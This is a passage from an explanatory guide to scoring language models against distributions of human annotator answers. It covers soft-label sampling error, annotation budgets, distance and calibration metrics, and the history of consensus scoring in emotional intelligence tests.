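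Split-half reliability gives researchers a human reference point for a model's correlation with people. Wu and colleagues use it this way in CogGym, where it is 0.93 for text, expressed as a squared correlation. It isn't a strict ceiling either, because a second group of people would add its own sampling noise, while a model's predictions contain none. If the full sample of 20 has a reliability of 0.89, a model that predicted the population's averages perfectly would correlate with the sample at the square root of 0.89, or 0.94.

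A high correlation can also hide a constant difference. If a model rated every message ten points angrier than people did, the correlation would not change. The choice of items matters too, since two halves will easily agree on the order of messages that range from delighted to furious. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* covers generalizability theory, a more detailed approach in which researchers estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as the items or the raters, and then work out how many of each they need.

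### How precise is a soft label?

A soft label is an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Its typical error is the standard error, √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true share of people who would choose an answer and n is the number of annotators. The usual margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error.

The table shows the standard error for a true share of 0.6. The last column shows how far, on average, a perfect prediction of 0.5 would be from the share observed in the sample when the population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question.

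| Annotators | Standard error when the true share is 0.6 | Average miss of a perfect prediction on a 50/50 question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The ten votes on "Fine, do what you want" are therefore compatible with anything from about 30% to 90% of people choosing "annoyed". With five annotators, the observed share can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so even a perfect prediction of 0.5 will differ from the observed share by at least 0.1.

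Adding more questions doesn't remove this error from a model's average score. With five annotators per question, a perfect model would still miss by about 0.19 on average across 10,000 evenly divided questions. Researchers can still compare two models, because the same noise affects both, but it shrinks the difference between their scores. For example, a model that predicts 0.7 on these questions is always wrong by 0.2. With five annotators, its average miss is 0.25, only 0.06 worse than the perfect model's. With 100 annotators, its average miss is 0.20 and the perfect model's is 0.04, so the difference grows to 0.16.

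### More items or more annotators?

A budget of 1,000 labels could cover one label for each of 1,000 questions or 100 labels for each of ten. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to test which is better for comparing two models. They fitted a statistical model to existing labels for comments, chatbot conversations and tweets, and used it to generate artificial human answers. Simulated model A had the same answer distribution as people, and model B had that distribution with 30% of it replaced by random noise. The table shows the smallest budget, among those tried, at which a statistical test could detect that A was better. The distributional measure takes the difference between the model's share and people's share for each answer, and adds these up.

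| What people judged | Accuracy against the majority vote | Distributional measure |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 items × 1 label | 8 items × 120 labels |
| Safety of chatbot replies | 1,000 × 1 | 6 × 80 |
| Offensive texts | 1,250 × 2 | 7 × 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 options | 250 × 1 | 6 × 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 options | 5 × 100 | 1 × 240 |

Accuracy mostly worked best with many items and one or two labels each. In these simulations, each model answered every item as many times as the human annotators did, and its most common answer was scored. With more answers per item, model B's noise tended to cancel out, and its majority answer became about as accurate as model A's. The distributional measure needed fewer labels in total in four of the five cases, but dozens or hundreds per item.

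A benchmark needs more than one tweet, despite the result in the last cell. Model B was slightly wrong about nearly every item, so a few items were enough to detect its errors. A real model might handle sarcasm well and politeness badly, and a test with eight items could easily miss that. The advantage of many annotators also depended on the statistical method. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval on the distributional measure at the same budgets, the best number of annotators per item was between one and eight. They haven't checked their recommendations against newly collected human data.

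Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that builders who care about the range of opinion often need more than ten annotators per item, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, needed more labels when they simulated ratings on a scale and measured how far each model's average was from people's. Even with 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to establish which model was better. The simulated models were probably harder to tell apart, since the distortion added to the worse one was only 5% or 10%.

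All of these simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person. But the same people usually label many items, so one lenient annotator can shift dozens of labels in the same direction. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) therefore resampled real annotators together with their labels. For toxic comments, which annotators had labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For the chatbot conversations, 5,000 labels were enough to compare accuracy when model B had 30% noise, but 50,000 were too few when it had 20%. At 20% noise, one distributional measure still worked with 2,500 labels, using 100 annotators per conversation.

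For the toxic comments, the best number of annotators for distributional measures was often only 10 or 20. But each comment had only five original annotators, so a simulated group of 20 repeated those same five people. When the researchers cut the chatbot data down to five annotators, the results resembled those for the toxic comments, so the lower figure may reflect a lack of data.

In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They took 1,514 entailment items with 100 labels each, assumed that every item had one true class, and inferred that class from voting patterns across the whole dataset. For instance, an item with 60 votes for neutral, 40 for contradiction and none for entailment probably belongs to contradiction, because truly neutral items usually attract some votes for entailment. They then tested whether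 the boundaries between the classes shifted with less data. With 1,000 items, the boundaries were unstable at five labels per item, fairly stable at 25, and improved little beyond 50. With 100 labels per item, 100 items gave reasonable boundaries, and 500 gave almost the same ones as the full set. The items were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so easier items might need fewer labels.

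None of these studies used theory-of-mind questions, but the same sampling arithmetic applies. For false-belief questions with an obvious answer, a few annotators can catch a wrong answer key, and the rest of the budget is better spent on more questions. For questions about feelings or intentions, 25 annotators would give a rough soft label, but measuring differences of a few percentage points would require hundreds of annotators. A builder could start with five labels per question and buy more where people disagree. This would miss some contested questions, since five readers would agree unanimously on the question about Omar 17% of the time.

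### Whose answers the sample represents

More annotators reduce random error, but they don't correct an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's intended users grew up with the custom of refusing food once, and 90% of them think Omar wants more stew, compared with 10% of everyone else. The true share of "yes" answers is then 34%. If only 10% of the available crowd workers know the custom, 18% of the workers will answer "yes". With 10,000 such workers, the standard error would be below half a percentage point, but the estimate would still be 16 points too low. Split-half reliability would not reveal this bias, because both halves would share it.

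In *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, Pandita and Homan (2026) cite studies that link disagreement to annotators' race, gender, age, education, first language and beliefs. They also describe research that compared how offensive different political groups in the United States found online comments. Republicans agreed least among themselves, Democrats agreed least with other groups, and Independents agreed most both among themselves and with other groups. Equal numbers of annotators from each group would therefore give less precise results for some groups than for others. The annotators of one set of comments also predicted whether people with other political views would be offended. Such predictions could show whether one group can stand in for another, which would itself require a good deal of social reasoning.

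If the builder has recorded who gave which answer, weighting can correct an unbalanced sample. In Omar's case, the builder would calculate the share of "yes" separately for people who know the custom and people who don't, then combine the two in the proportions 30 to 70. But a sample of 100 crowd workers would contain only about ten who know the custom, so the standard error for that group would be almost 10 percentage points. Recruiting more of them would work better. The gold label is a harder problem. Even in a perfectly representative sample, only 34% would answer "yes", so the majority vote would still be "no". *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites research in which keeping the disagreement made minority views visible. For Omar's question, that would mean publishing each group's share separately.

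## How is a model scored against a distribution of answers?

Distributional scoring measures how close a model comes to a soft label, whereas scoring against a gold label records only a match or a miss. The ten annotators who read "Fine, do what you want" produced the soft label 0.6 for annoyed, 0.3 for hurt and 0.1 for indifferent. Suppose three models give these probabilities for the same answers (different ways of getting probabilities out of a model can give different results).

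| | Annoyed | Hurt | Indifferent | Accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.26 |

All three put "annoyed" first, so all three are correct by accuracy. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the human share p and the model's probability q, ignoring their signs:

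total variation distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

For model A this is ½ × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.40. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is also the largest gap, over all possible events, between the model's probability and the share of people. Model A gives no chance to "something other than annoyed", which four of the ten annotators chose, so the gap is again 0.40.

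Model C's score may look generous, since C barely prefers one answer to another. It beats A only because this message divides people. If 95% of annotators had chosen "annoyed" and 5% "hurt", A's distance would be 0.05 and C's 0.61. In a test that mixes these two kinds of message, A would have the lower average distance unless more than 80% of the messages were contested. The average therefore depends on the share of contested questions in the test, so it helps to report contested and clear questions separately.

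### What the other measures punish

Manhattan distance is the same sum without the halving, so it always ranks models in the same order. The Brier score, which Sicilia and Alikhani used with outcomes of 0 or 1, also works with human shares:

Brier score = Σ (p − q)²

The Brier score squares each error, so one error of 0.4 adds as much to the total as sixteen errors of 0.1. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) notes that this makes the score particularly sensitive to overconfidence. Model A's total variation distance is about one and a half times C's, but its Brier score is more than twice C's.

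Cross-entropy measures how surprising the votes are, given the model's probabilities:

cross-entropy = −Σ p × log₂ q

Each vote carries a penalty, which is larger when the model gave the chosen answer a lower probability. The penalty is 1 bit for an answer with a probability of 0.5, 2 bits for 0.25, and 3 bits for 0.125. The cross-entropy is the average penalty per vote, which for model B is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.33 bits. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Model A gave "hurt" a probability of zero, but three people chose it, so A's cross-entropy is infinite.

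Even a perfect model pays something, because nobody can predict each vote when people disagree. That minimum is the entropy of the human distribution, 1.30 bits here. Subtracting it leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p × log₂ (p ÷ q)

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes KL divergence as the expected excess surprisal from using the model's distribution in place of the human one. It is zero when the two distributions match and still infinite for model A.

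Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the infinity by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, M:

JS = ½ × KL(p‖M) + ½ × KL(q‖M)

The midpoint between the people and model A is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), which gives some probability to every answer that anyone chose. With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1. Some researchers report its square root instead. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) does this and calls it the Jensen–Shannon distance. Taking the square root turns A's 0.24 into 0.49, so it matters which version a paper uses.

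| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Brier score | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy (bits) | infinite | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| KL divergence (bits) | infinite | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Every measure happens to rank B first and A last, but the rankings can differ. A fourth model, D, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, ties with B on total variation distance and on the Brier score. But its cross-entropy is infinite, which places it below C, because it gives zero probability to "indifferent", the answer one annotator in ten chose.

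D deserves its infinite score if that one annotator really read the message as indifferent, because D then ruled out something that happens fairly often. If the annotator clicked the wrong answer by mistake, D described all the attentive readers well and doesn't deserve the score. A program can avoid the infinity by replacing zeros with a tiny probability, but then the choice of replacement largely determines the score. Model A's cross-entropy would be about 4 bits with a replacement of one in a thousand and about 16 bits with one in a trillion.

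### The objections to cross-entropy

Earlier editions of the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues ran in 2025 used cross-entropy. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report on the previous edition, describes cross-entropy as preferable to the F-score for subjective tasks but notes that it has two faults, and credits Rizzi's team with a detailed discussion of the metrics.

One fault of cross-entropy is that its minimum depends on how much annotators disagree. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a perfect prediction scores 1 bit. If they all say yes, a model that gives "yes" a probability of only 0.6 scores 0.74 bits, which is better because lower scores are better, even though its prediction is 40 percentage points off. Average cross-entropies from two datasets are therefore not comparable unless annotators disagree equally in both.

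Cross-entropy's other fault is that it is asymmetric. If people split 50 to 50 and the model assigns 95% to the first answer, cross-entropy is 1.20 bits above its minimum. If people split 95 to 5 and the model assigns 50%, it is 0.71 bits above, although the gap is 45 points in both cases. KL divergence subtracts that minimum but is still asymmetric.

Rizzi and colleagues followed this up in 2024 by comparing several soft measures. Leonardelli and colleagues report that Rizzi's team showed that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit yes-or-no tasks better. (Euclidean distance is the square root of the Brier score for a single item.) Rizzi's team also warned that the measures they examined had limits as fair comparisons when there are more than two classes. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped cross-entropy as a result.

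The asymmetry is easier to defend than the minimum. Someone who calls an event nearly impossible makes a stronger claim than someone who calls it a toss-up, and perhaps deserves a larger penalty if it happens.

Cross-entropy also has an advantage when there are few votes. Baan and colleagues describe total variation distance as a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives a model its best expected score for reporting the true probabilities. This is approximately true with 100 votes per question, as in their data, but false with only a handful. Suppose 70% of all readers would say Omar doesn't want more stew, and a single annotator labels the question. A prediction of 0.7 will miss by 0.42 on average, while a prediction of 1 will miss by only 0.30. With five annotators, the best prediction is 0.8. Total variation and Manhattan distance therefore reward some overconfidence on small samples.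 The average cross-entropy and the average Brier score are lowest at 0.7 however few people vote. The Brier score also never becomes infinite, so it is probably the safer choice for a benchmark with five annotators per question.

### Ratings and response sets

None of these measures accounts for the order of the answers. On the sarcasm scale from 1 to 6, the reply "hi" got 50% 1s, 25% 2s and 25% 3s. A model that predicts all 2s has a Manhattan distance of 1.5 from these ratings. A model that predicts all 6s, meaning that everyone would find "hi" completely sarcastic, has a distance of 2. The second prediction is absurd, but its distance is larger only because it matches none of the ratings, while the first matches a quarter of them.

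Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, also counts how far off the ratings are. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper from one of the competing teams, defines it as the minimum "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. To turn the human ratings into all 2s, half of them must move up one step and a quarter must move down one step:

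0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75

To turn them into all 6s, they must move five, four and three steps:

0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.25

*AcuityBench* (2026) uses a shortcut for ordered scales, in its case four levels of medical urgency. The shortcut is to find the share of ratings at or below each point on the scale in each distribution, then add up the absolute differences between those shares. The human shares are 0.5, 0.75 and then 1 at every later point. If every rating is 2, the shares are 0 and then 1, so the differences are 0.5 and 0.25, which again add up to 0.75.

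| Prediction | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance | Wasserstein ÷ range of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2s | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| All 3s | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| All 4s | 2 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| All 6s | 2 | 4.25 | 0.85 |

The last column matters when scales differ in length. In Leonardelli and colleagues' competition, the lowest average distance was 0.75 for sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, and 0.98 for whether two questions were paraphrases, rated from −5 to 5. Dividing by the ranges of 5 and 10 gives 0.15 and 0.10, so sarcasm then has the larger distance. Wu and colleagues divide by the range in CogGym for this reason, and use Jensen–Shannon divergence for questions with unordered options.

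Wasserstein distance assumes that every step on the scale is equally large, though the step from "not at all sarcastic" to 2 may mean more to people than the step from 4 to 5. It can also miss a split among annotators. If half of them say 1 and half say 6, a model that puts all its probability on a single rating gets a distance of 2.5, whichever rating it is. Manhattan distance is more useful here because it gives 1 to a model that always predicts 1, which matches half the annotators, and 2 to a model that always predicts 3, which matches none.

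Feelings have no natural order. A builder who wanted "delighted" to count as a worse mistake than "hurt" would have to decide how far each is from "annoyed", and people would disagree about those distances too.

Response sets need another adjustment because each annotator can accept several options, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Leonardelli and colleagues treat each option as a separate yes-or-no question and compare the share of annotators who included it with the model's prediction. The shares alone don't show which answers were chosen together. If half the annotators accept "annoyed" and "hurt" and the other half accept only "indifferent", each answer gets 50%. Each would also get 50% if half accepted only "annoyed" and the other half accepted "hurt" and "indifferent".

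### Finding the questions that divide people

A developer may want to predict which questions people will disagree about, to send them to a human reviewer. A model with a low average distance may still be unable to do this. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) scores this ability separately from distance.

Mean absolute difference is the average gap between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of people who said yes. Variance correlation starts from the variance of the answers to each question:

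variance = p × (1 − p)

The human variance on a question is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25, its maximum, when people split evenly. The variance correlation is the correlation, across questions, between the human variance and the variance implied by the model's probabilities. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly. The three models below are invented.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean absolute difference | Variance correlation |
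|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people saying yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | | |
| Hedging model | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.18 | −0.90 |
| Overconfident model | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Contrary model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

Neither score can replace the other. The hedging and overconfident models are equally far from people on average, but the hedging model is most confident on question 1, where people disagree most, while the overconfident model is least confident there. A reviewer could therefore use the overconfident model's probabilities to choose which questions to check, even though those probabilities are all too high. The contrary model has a perfect variance correlation even though it gives the unpopular answer to questions 2 and 3, because a share of 0.2 has the same variance as a share of 0.8.

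With three or more options, researchers can correlate entropies instead of variances. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used this method to test whether label smoothing could replace human votes. Label smoothing takes some probability from the gold label and spreads it evenly over all the options, so every question gets the same amount of uncertainty. With three options, for example, the training target might be 87% for the gold label and about 7% for each of the other two. Kohli trained a small language model on about 2,200 entailment items with 100 votes each and tested it on 467 more.

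| Trained on | KL divergence from people | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed gold labels | 0.175 | 0.48 |
| Soft labels | 0.136 | 0.64 |

Smoothing improved KL divergence by more than half as much as soft labels did, without any extra votes. It did nothing for the entropy correlation, because it makes every label equally uncertain and so a model can't learn from the labels which questions are contested. With the heaviest smoothing, the model had slightly lower divergence than with soft-label training on the most contested third of the questions (0.143 against 0.167), but more than twice the divergence on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). Ten annotators per item were enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, while the entropy correlation kept improving up to somewhere between 20 and 50.

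Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, describe a related problem. Five people judged each of 1,482 tweets on whether it leaves part of its argument unsaid. In one tweet, for example, the writer refuses a COVID vaccine out of a wish to have children, which relies on the unstated claim that the vaccine causes infertility. When the annotators split three to two, a model that always outputs 0.5 is only 0.1 from the share who said yes, so it does well on contested tweets without using their content. But because its uncertainty never varies, it can't rank contested tweets as more uncertain than clear ones.

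They also trained a model to predict the number of votes out of five, using two quantities instead of a single probability: which way readers lean, and how certain the model is of that. A probability of 0.5 alone can mean that readers are evenly split, in which case five votes will be unanimous only 6% of the time. It can also mean that the model is completely uncertain which way they lean, in which case every vote count is equally likely and the five votes will be unanimous a third of the time. The new model's F-score was 0.675, against 0.671 for a model trained on ordinary soft labels. That difference is well within chance, so a leaderboard based on gold labels would have shown no meaningful improvement. But the new model's average Manhattan distance was 13% lower, and the correlation between its uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.17 to 0.28.

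### Calibration against human votes

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Researchers usually test language models the same way. They group a model's answers by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that match the gold label, and average the gaps. The result is called the expected calibration error.

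Baan and colleagues show that calibration error is misleading when people disagree. If 100 messages each split readers 60%, 30% and 10% among three answers, with "annoyed" always the most popular, a model that reproduces these shares exactly will match every gold label with its top answer. Its accuracy is 1 but its confidence is 0.6, so its calibration error is 0.4, as if it were badly underconfident. It could reduce the error to zero by giving "annoyed" a probability of 1 every time, as model A does, but it would then misrepresent how readers answered.

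The same thing happened with real data. Baan and colleagues used about 1,500 entailment items with 100 votes each and compared RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, with an "oracle" that reported the human vote shares. The oracle's calibration error was 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. They then corrected RoBERTa with temperature scaling, a standard method that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same rule. Its calibration error fell to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human votes only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling produced fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the human votes exactly.

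Baan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring calibration on each question, using the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares. They also use two less demanding checks. The first is the difference between the model's entropy and people's, which shows whether the model's probabilities are as spread out as people's votes but not whether they favor the same answers. The second is the share of questions on which the model ranks all the answers in the same order as people do. To see what a good result looks like, they also drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and scored them as if they were a model's prediction. Two such samples had almost identical patterns of error, while RoBERTa's errors extended to much higher values, with or without the correction.

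Pastor and Oostdijk keep the grouping but replace the gold label with votes. Among tweets the model scores 0.6, about 60% of votes should be for an unstated argument. This suits small samples because errors in individual soft labels partly cancel out within a group. However, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it answers 0.3 for every tweet when 30% of all votes are "yes".

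Kohli closes the loophole by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variation between questions

Resolution measures how much the human shares differ between groups of questions to which the model gives different probabilities. Suppose that 90% of people say yes to half the questions and 10% say yes to the other half. If we count only the probability of "yes", the variation between questions is 0.4² = 0.16. A model that always gives 0.5 has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.16. A model that gives 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second also has no calibration error, but its resolution is 0.16, so it scores 0.

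Good calibration in the usual sense also doesn't show that a model anticipates disagreement. Ni and colleagues give the example of a question on which 60% of annotators choose the majority label. A model that predicts this label with complete confidence has no calibration error, even though it assigns no probability to the labels chosen by the other 40%.

### Predicting individual annotators

Individual labels allow a stricter test, in which the model must predict what each annotator said. Leonardelli and colleagues score predictions of categories by the error rate, the share of annotators whose answer the system got wrong. For ratings, they use the average size of the error divided by the range of the scale.

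The annotators A812, A813, A814 and A815 gave the reply "hi" ratings of 1, 3, 1 and 2. A system that predicted 1, 1, 3 and 2 would have a perfect soft label, because both sets of ratings contain two 1s, a 2 and a 3. But it would have swapped the ratings of A813 and A814. Its error rate would be 50%, and its average error, divided by the range of the six-point scale, would be (0 + 2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 ÷ 5 = 0.20.

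Such scores can also reward a system for erasing disagreement. If each of the ten readers of "Fine, do what you want" is 60% likely to say "annoyed", the best guess for each is "annoyed". These ten guesses give the system the lowest expected error rate, but together they form model A's distribution. This is mainly a problem when the system knows little about the individual readers. The three best teams in the competition all built their soft labels from predictions for individual annotators, so these predictions must have preserved much of the disagreement.

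A simple baseline helps to show how much a system has learned. For irony, a baseline that always gave the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the best system. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. On sarcasm ratings, the average error was 0.24 for the baseline and 0.16 for the best system. All the annotators in the test had also labelled training items, so the results don't show whether any system could predict the answers of someone new.

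Pastor and Oostdijk use annotators' identities differently. When the other four annotators agreed, one of their five annotators dissented 1.4% of the time and another 16.5%, so a lone dissent is much more unusual for the first. Their measure correlates how surprising each vote is under the model's probabilities with how unusual it is for the person who cast it. A high correlation means that the model's errors are mainly on votes that are out of character, which are more likely to be slips. The model isn't given the voters' identities, so the measure doesn't test whether it can predict individuals. The measure also doesn't establish which votes are mistakes, since a person can be regularly careless or have an unusual but sound reading of a single tweet.

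### Reasons and coherent people

Distances between distributions don't show why a model gave its answers. One model might give "no" a probability of 0.7 on Omar's question because his refusal could be politeness. Another might give the same probability because it learned that "no" is right about 70% of the time in questions with this wording, and both would get the same score. As Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge, these measures also don't distinguish valid differences in interpretation from inconsistent labelling in the human answers.

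A model can also match the distribution of answers to every question without describing a plausible group of people. Suppose that researchers ask 100 readers whether Omar wants more stew and whether the host should offer it again. Thirty say yes to both because they know the custom of refusing once, and the other 70 say no to both. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 each time has a distance of zero on both questions. But if a researcher draws 100 simulated readers from it, treating the two questions separately, about 42 of them will say yes to one question and no to the other, which none of the real readers did.

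| Answers (wants more, offer again) | People | Simulated readers (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 30 | 9 |
| Yes, no | 0 | 21 |
| No, yes | 0 | 21 |
| No, no | 70 | 49 |

Forty-two of the simulated readers hold a combination of views that no real reader held. The total variation distance between the two columns is 0.42. A builder who has kept individual labels can calculate this distance for a pair of questions, but ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, far too many to estimate the frequency of each from a sample of ordinary size.

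Ying and colleagues recommend giving the model a particular person's traits and checking that its answers to related questions stay consistent with that person, since one person's errors resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. Combining the answers of many such individuals would then give the distribution for the population. Baan and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own measures, because one set of votes may combine several groups and represent none of them.

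The choice of score depends largely on the form in which the builder has kept the labels.

| Label type | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | Accuracy | Ignores everything except the model's top answer |
| Soft label, unordered answers, many annotators | Total variation or Jensen–Shannon | Counts every wrong answer as equally wrong |
| Soft label, unordered answers, few annotators | Brier score | Lets a model rule out a rare answer at little cost |
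| Soft label, ordered ratings | Wasserstein distance, divided by the range | Assumes equal steps and can miss a split between extremes |
| Soft labels, to find contested questions | Variance or entropy correlation | Ignores which answer people prefer |
| Response sets | Manhattan distance for each option separately | Loses which answers people accept together |
| Individual labels, categories | Error rate | Rewards giving everyone the most likely answer |
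| Individual labels, ratings | Average error, divided by the range | Rewards safe guesses near the middle of a person's likely ratings |

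## What happened when psychologists scored social tests by consensus?

Psychologists had to decide how to score divided answers long before anyone tested a language model. John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso wanted to measure emotional intelligence, the ability to reason about emotions, as IQ tests measure other kinds of reasoning. Their questions had no obvious correct answers, so they used consensus scoring, which gives each answer credit according to the share of a reference group that chose it.

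Their best-known test, the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), has 141 questions about perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions. In some, the test-taker rates how strongly a face expresses an emotion. *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2001) gives an example of the scoring. If 56% of the reference group see a moderate amount of happiness in a face, anyone who gives the same answer scores 0.56. The reference group can be a sample of the general public, which grew to about 5,000 people, or 21 members of an international society of emotion researchers.

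### Why the commonest answer always pays best

Suppose "Fine, do what you want" were a question on such a test, and the reference group split 60%, 30% and 10% between annoyed, hurt and indifferent. A test-taker who always gives the commonest answer to questions like this earns 0.60 on average. Another test-taker knows exactly how people are divided and answers in the same proportions, choosing "annoyed" six times in ten, "hurt" three times and "indifferent" once:

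0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

The second test-taker knows more about people but gets less credit. Consensus credit ranks the three invented models from the comparison of distance measures in almost the opposite order to total variation distance.

| | Annoyed | Hurt | Indifferent | Average consensus credit | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
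| Exact match with people | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Consensus scoring therefore uses the distribution of answers without testing whether test-takers know it. The best strategy is still to pick the most common answer, as it is with a gold label chosen by majority vote, but "hurt" now earns 0.30 instead of nothing.

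Consensus scoring also gives questions very different weights. The less popular answer scores 0.90 less than the more popular one when the reference group splits 95 to 5, but only 0.10 less when it splits 55 to 45. A person's total therefore depends mainly on the questions that nearly everyone answers alike.

### Perceptive people and hard questions

Consensus scoring can penalize people who read a social cue more accurately than most. Suppose 70% of the reference group take a posed smile for real happiness, while 30% notice that the muscles around the eyes aren't moving and correctly judge it to be posed. If each answer's score is the share of the group that chose it, the correct answer earns 0.30 and the wrong one earns 0.70.

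Consensus scoring also makes it difficult to write hard questions. An arithmetic test can include a problem that only one person in ten solves, but if only one person in ten recognises an emotion, a wrong answer will earn the most credit under a public consensus. The closest substitute is a question that divides people, say 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% across four options. The best answer then earns just 0.05 more than the next, which does little to separate an excellent test-taker from a good one. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), Mayer, Caruso and colleagues acknowledged an early finding by Zeidner's group that the original test measured people of low ability fairly precisely and those of high ability much less so.

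Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews suggested in 2001 that a test scored by consensus might measure conformity. They pointed out that an emotionally intelligent person is sometimes a nonconformist, such as a writer who finds a new way to express a feeling. In their reply that year, Mayer and colleagues distinguished conformity from converging on a correct answer, as people do when they understand a text. They argued that a writer with original ideas still has to know how readers will react. They also noted that IQ tests depend on agreement. For example, the developers of a widely used IQ test decided among themselves how much credit to give different definitions of a word.

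The reply works well for questions about how most people would react, but less well for one of Mayer and colleagues' own examples, which asks why Billy beat up Bobby. Most people would probably say that Billy was unhappy with himself, but Mayer and colleagues cite research suggesting that bullies tend to have high self-esteem. A test-taker who answered from that research would lose credit. They respond that psychologists often reverse such findings. That is true, but it is a better reason to leave the question out than to reward the popular answer.

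Cultural minorities have a similar problem. In the earlier example of Omar and the stew, some people know the custom of refusing food once, and 90% of them say he wants more. Only 10% of everyone else says so, and the overall figure is 34%. With credit by share, people who know the custom average 0.37 on this question and the others average 0.63. With a majority key, the averages are 0.10 and 0.90. Credit by share therefore reduces the minority's penalty but doesn't remove it.

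"Consensus scoring" can refer to either method, and to several others. In 2004, MacCann, Roberts and colleagues compared five versions on two MSCEIT tasks taken by 102 people, in *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*. One version gave each answer credit according to the share of people who chose it, another gave credit only for the most common answer, and others scored answers by their distance from the group's. A report of a consensus score is therefore incomplete unless the version is named.

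### Do experts and the public produce the same key?

If consensus reveals correct answers, experts and the public should largely agree on them. Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews tested this on the MSCEIT's predecessor by scoring the same people's answers twice, once against experts' answers and once against the public's. The two sets of overall scores correlated at just 0.26, so they argued that at least one of the scoring keys had to be dropped.

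Mayer and colleagues replied that the "experts" had been two of the test's own authors, too few for a reliable key. They also traced the 0.26 to an extra statistical step, without which the correlation was 0.48. The poor match came mostly from questions about perceiving emotions, where the correlation was only 0.02. For the MSCEIT, they replaced the two authors with the 21 emotion researchers. When they scored more than 2,000 people with both the expert and public keys, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98.

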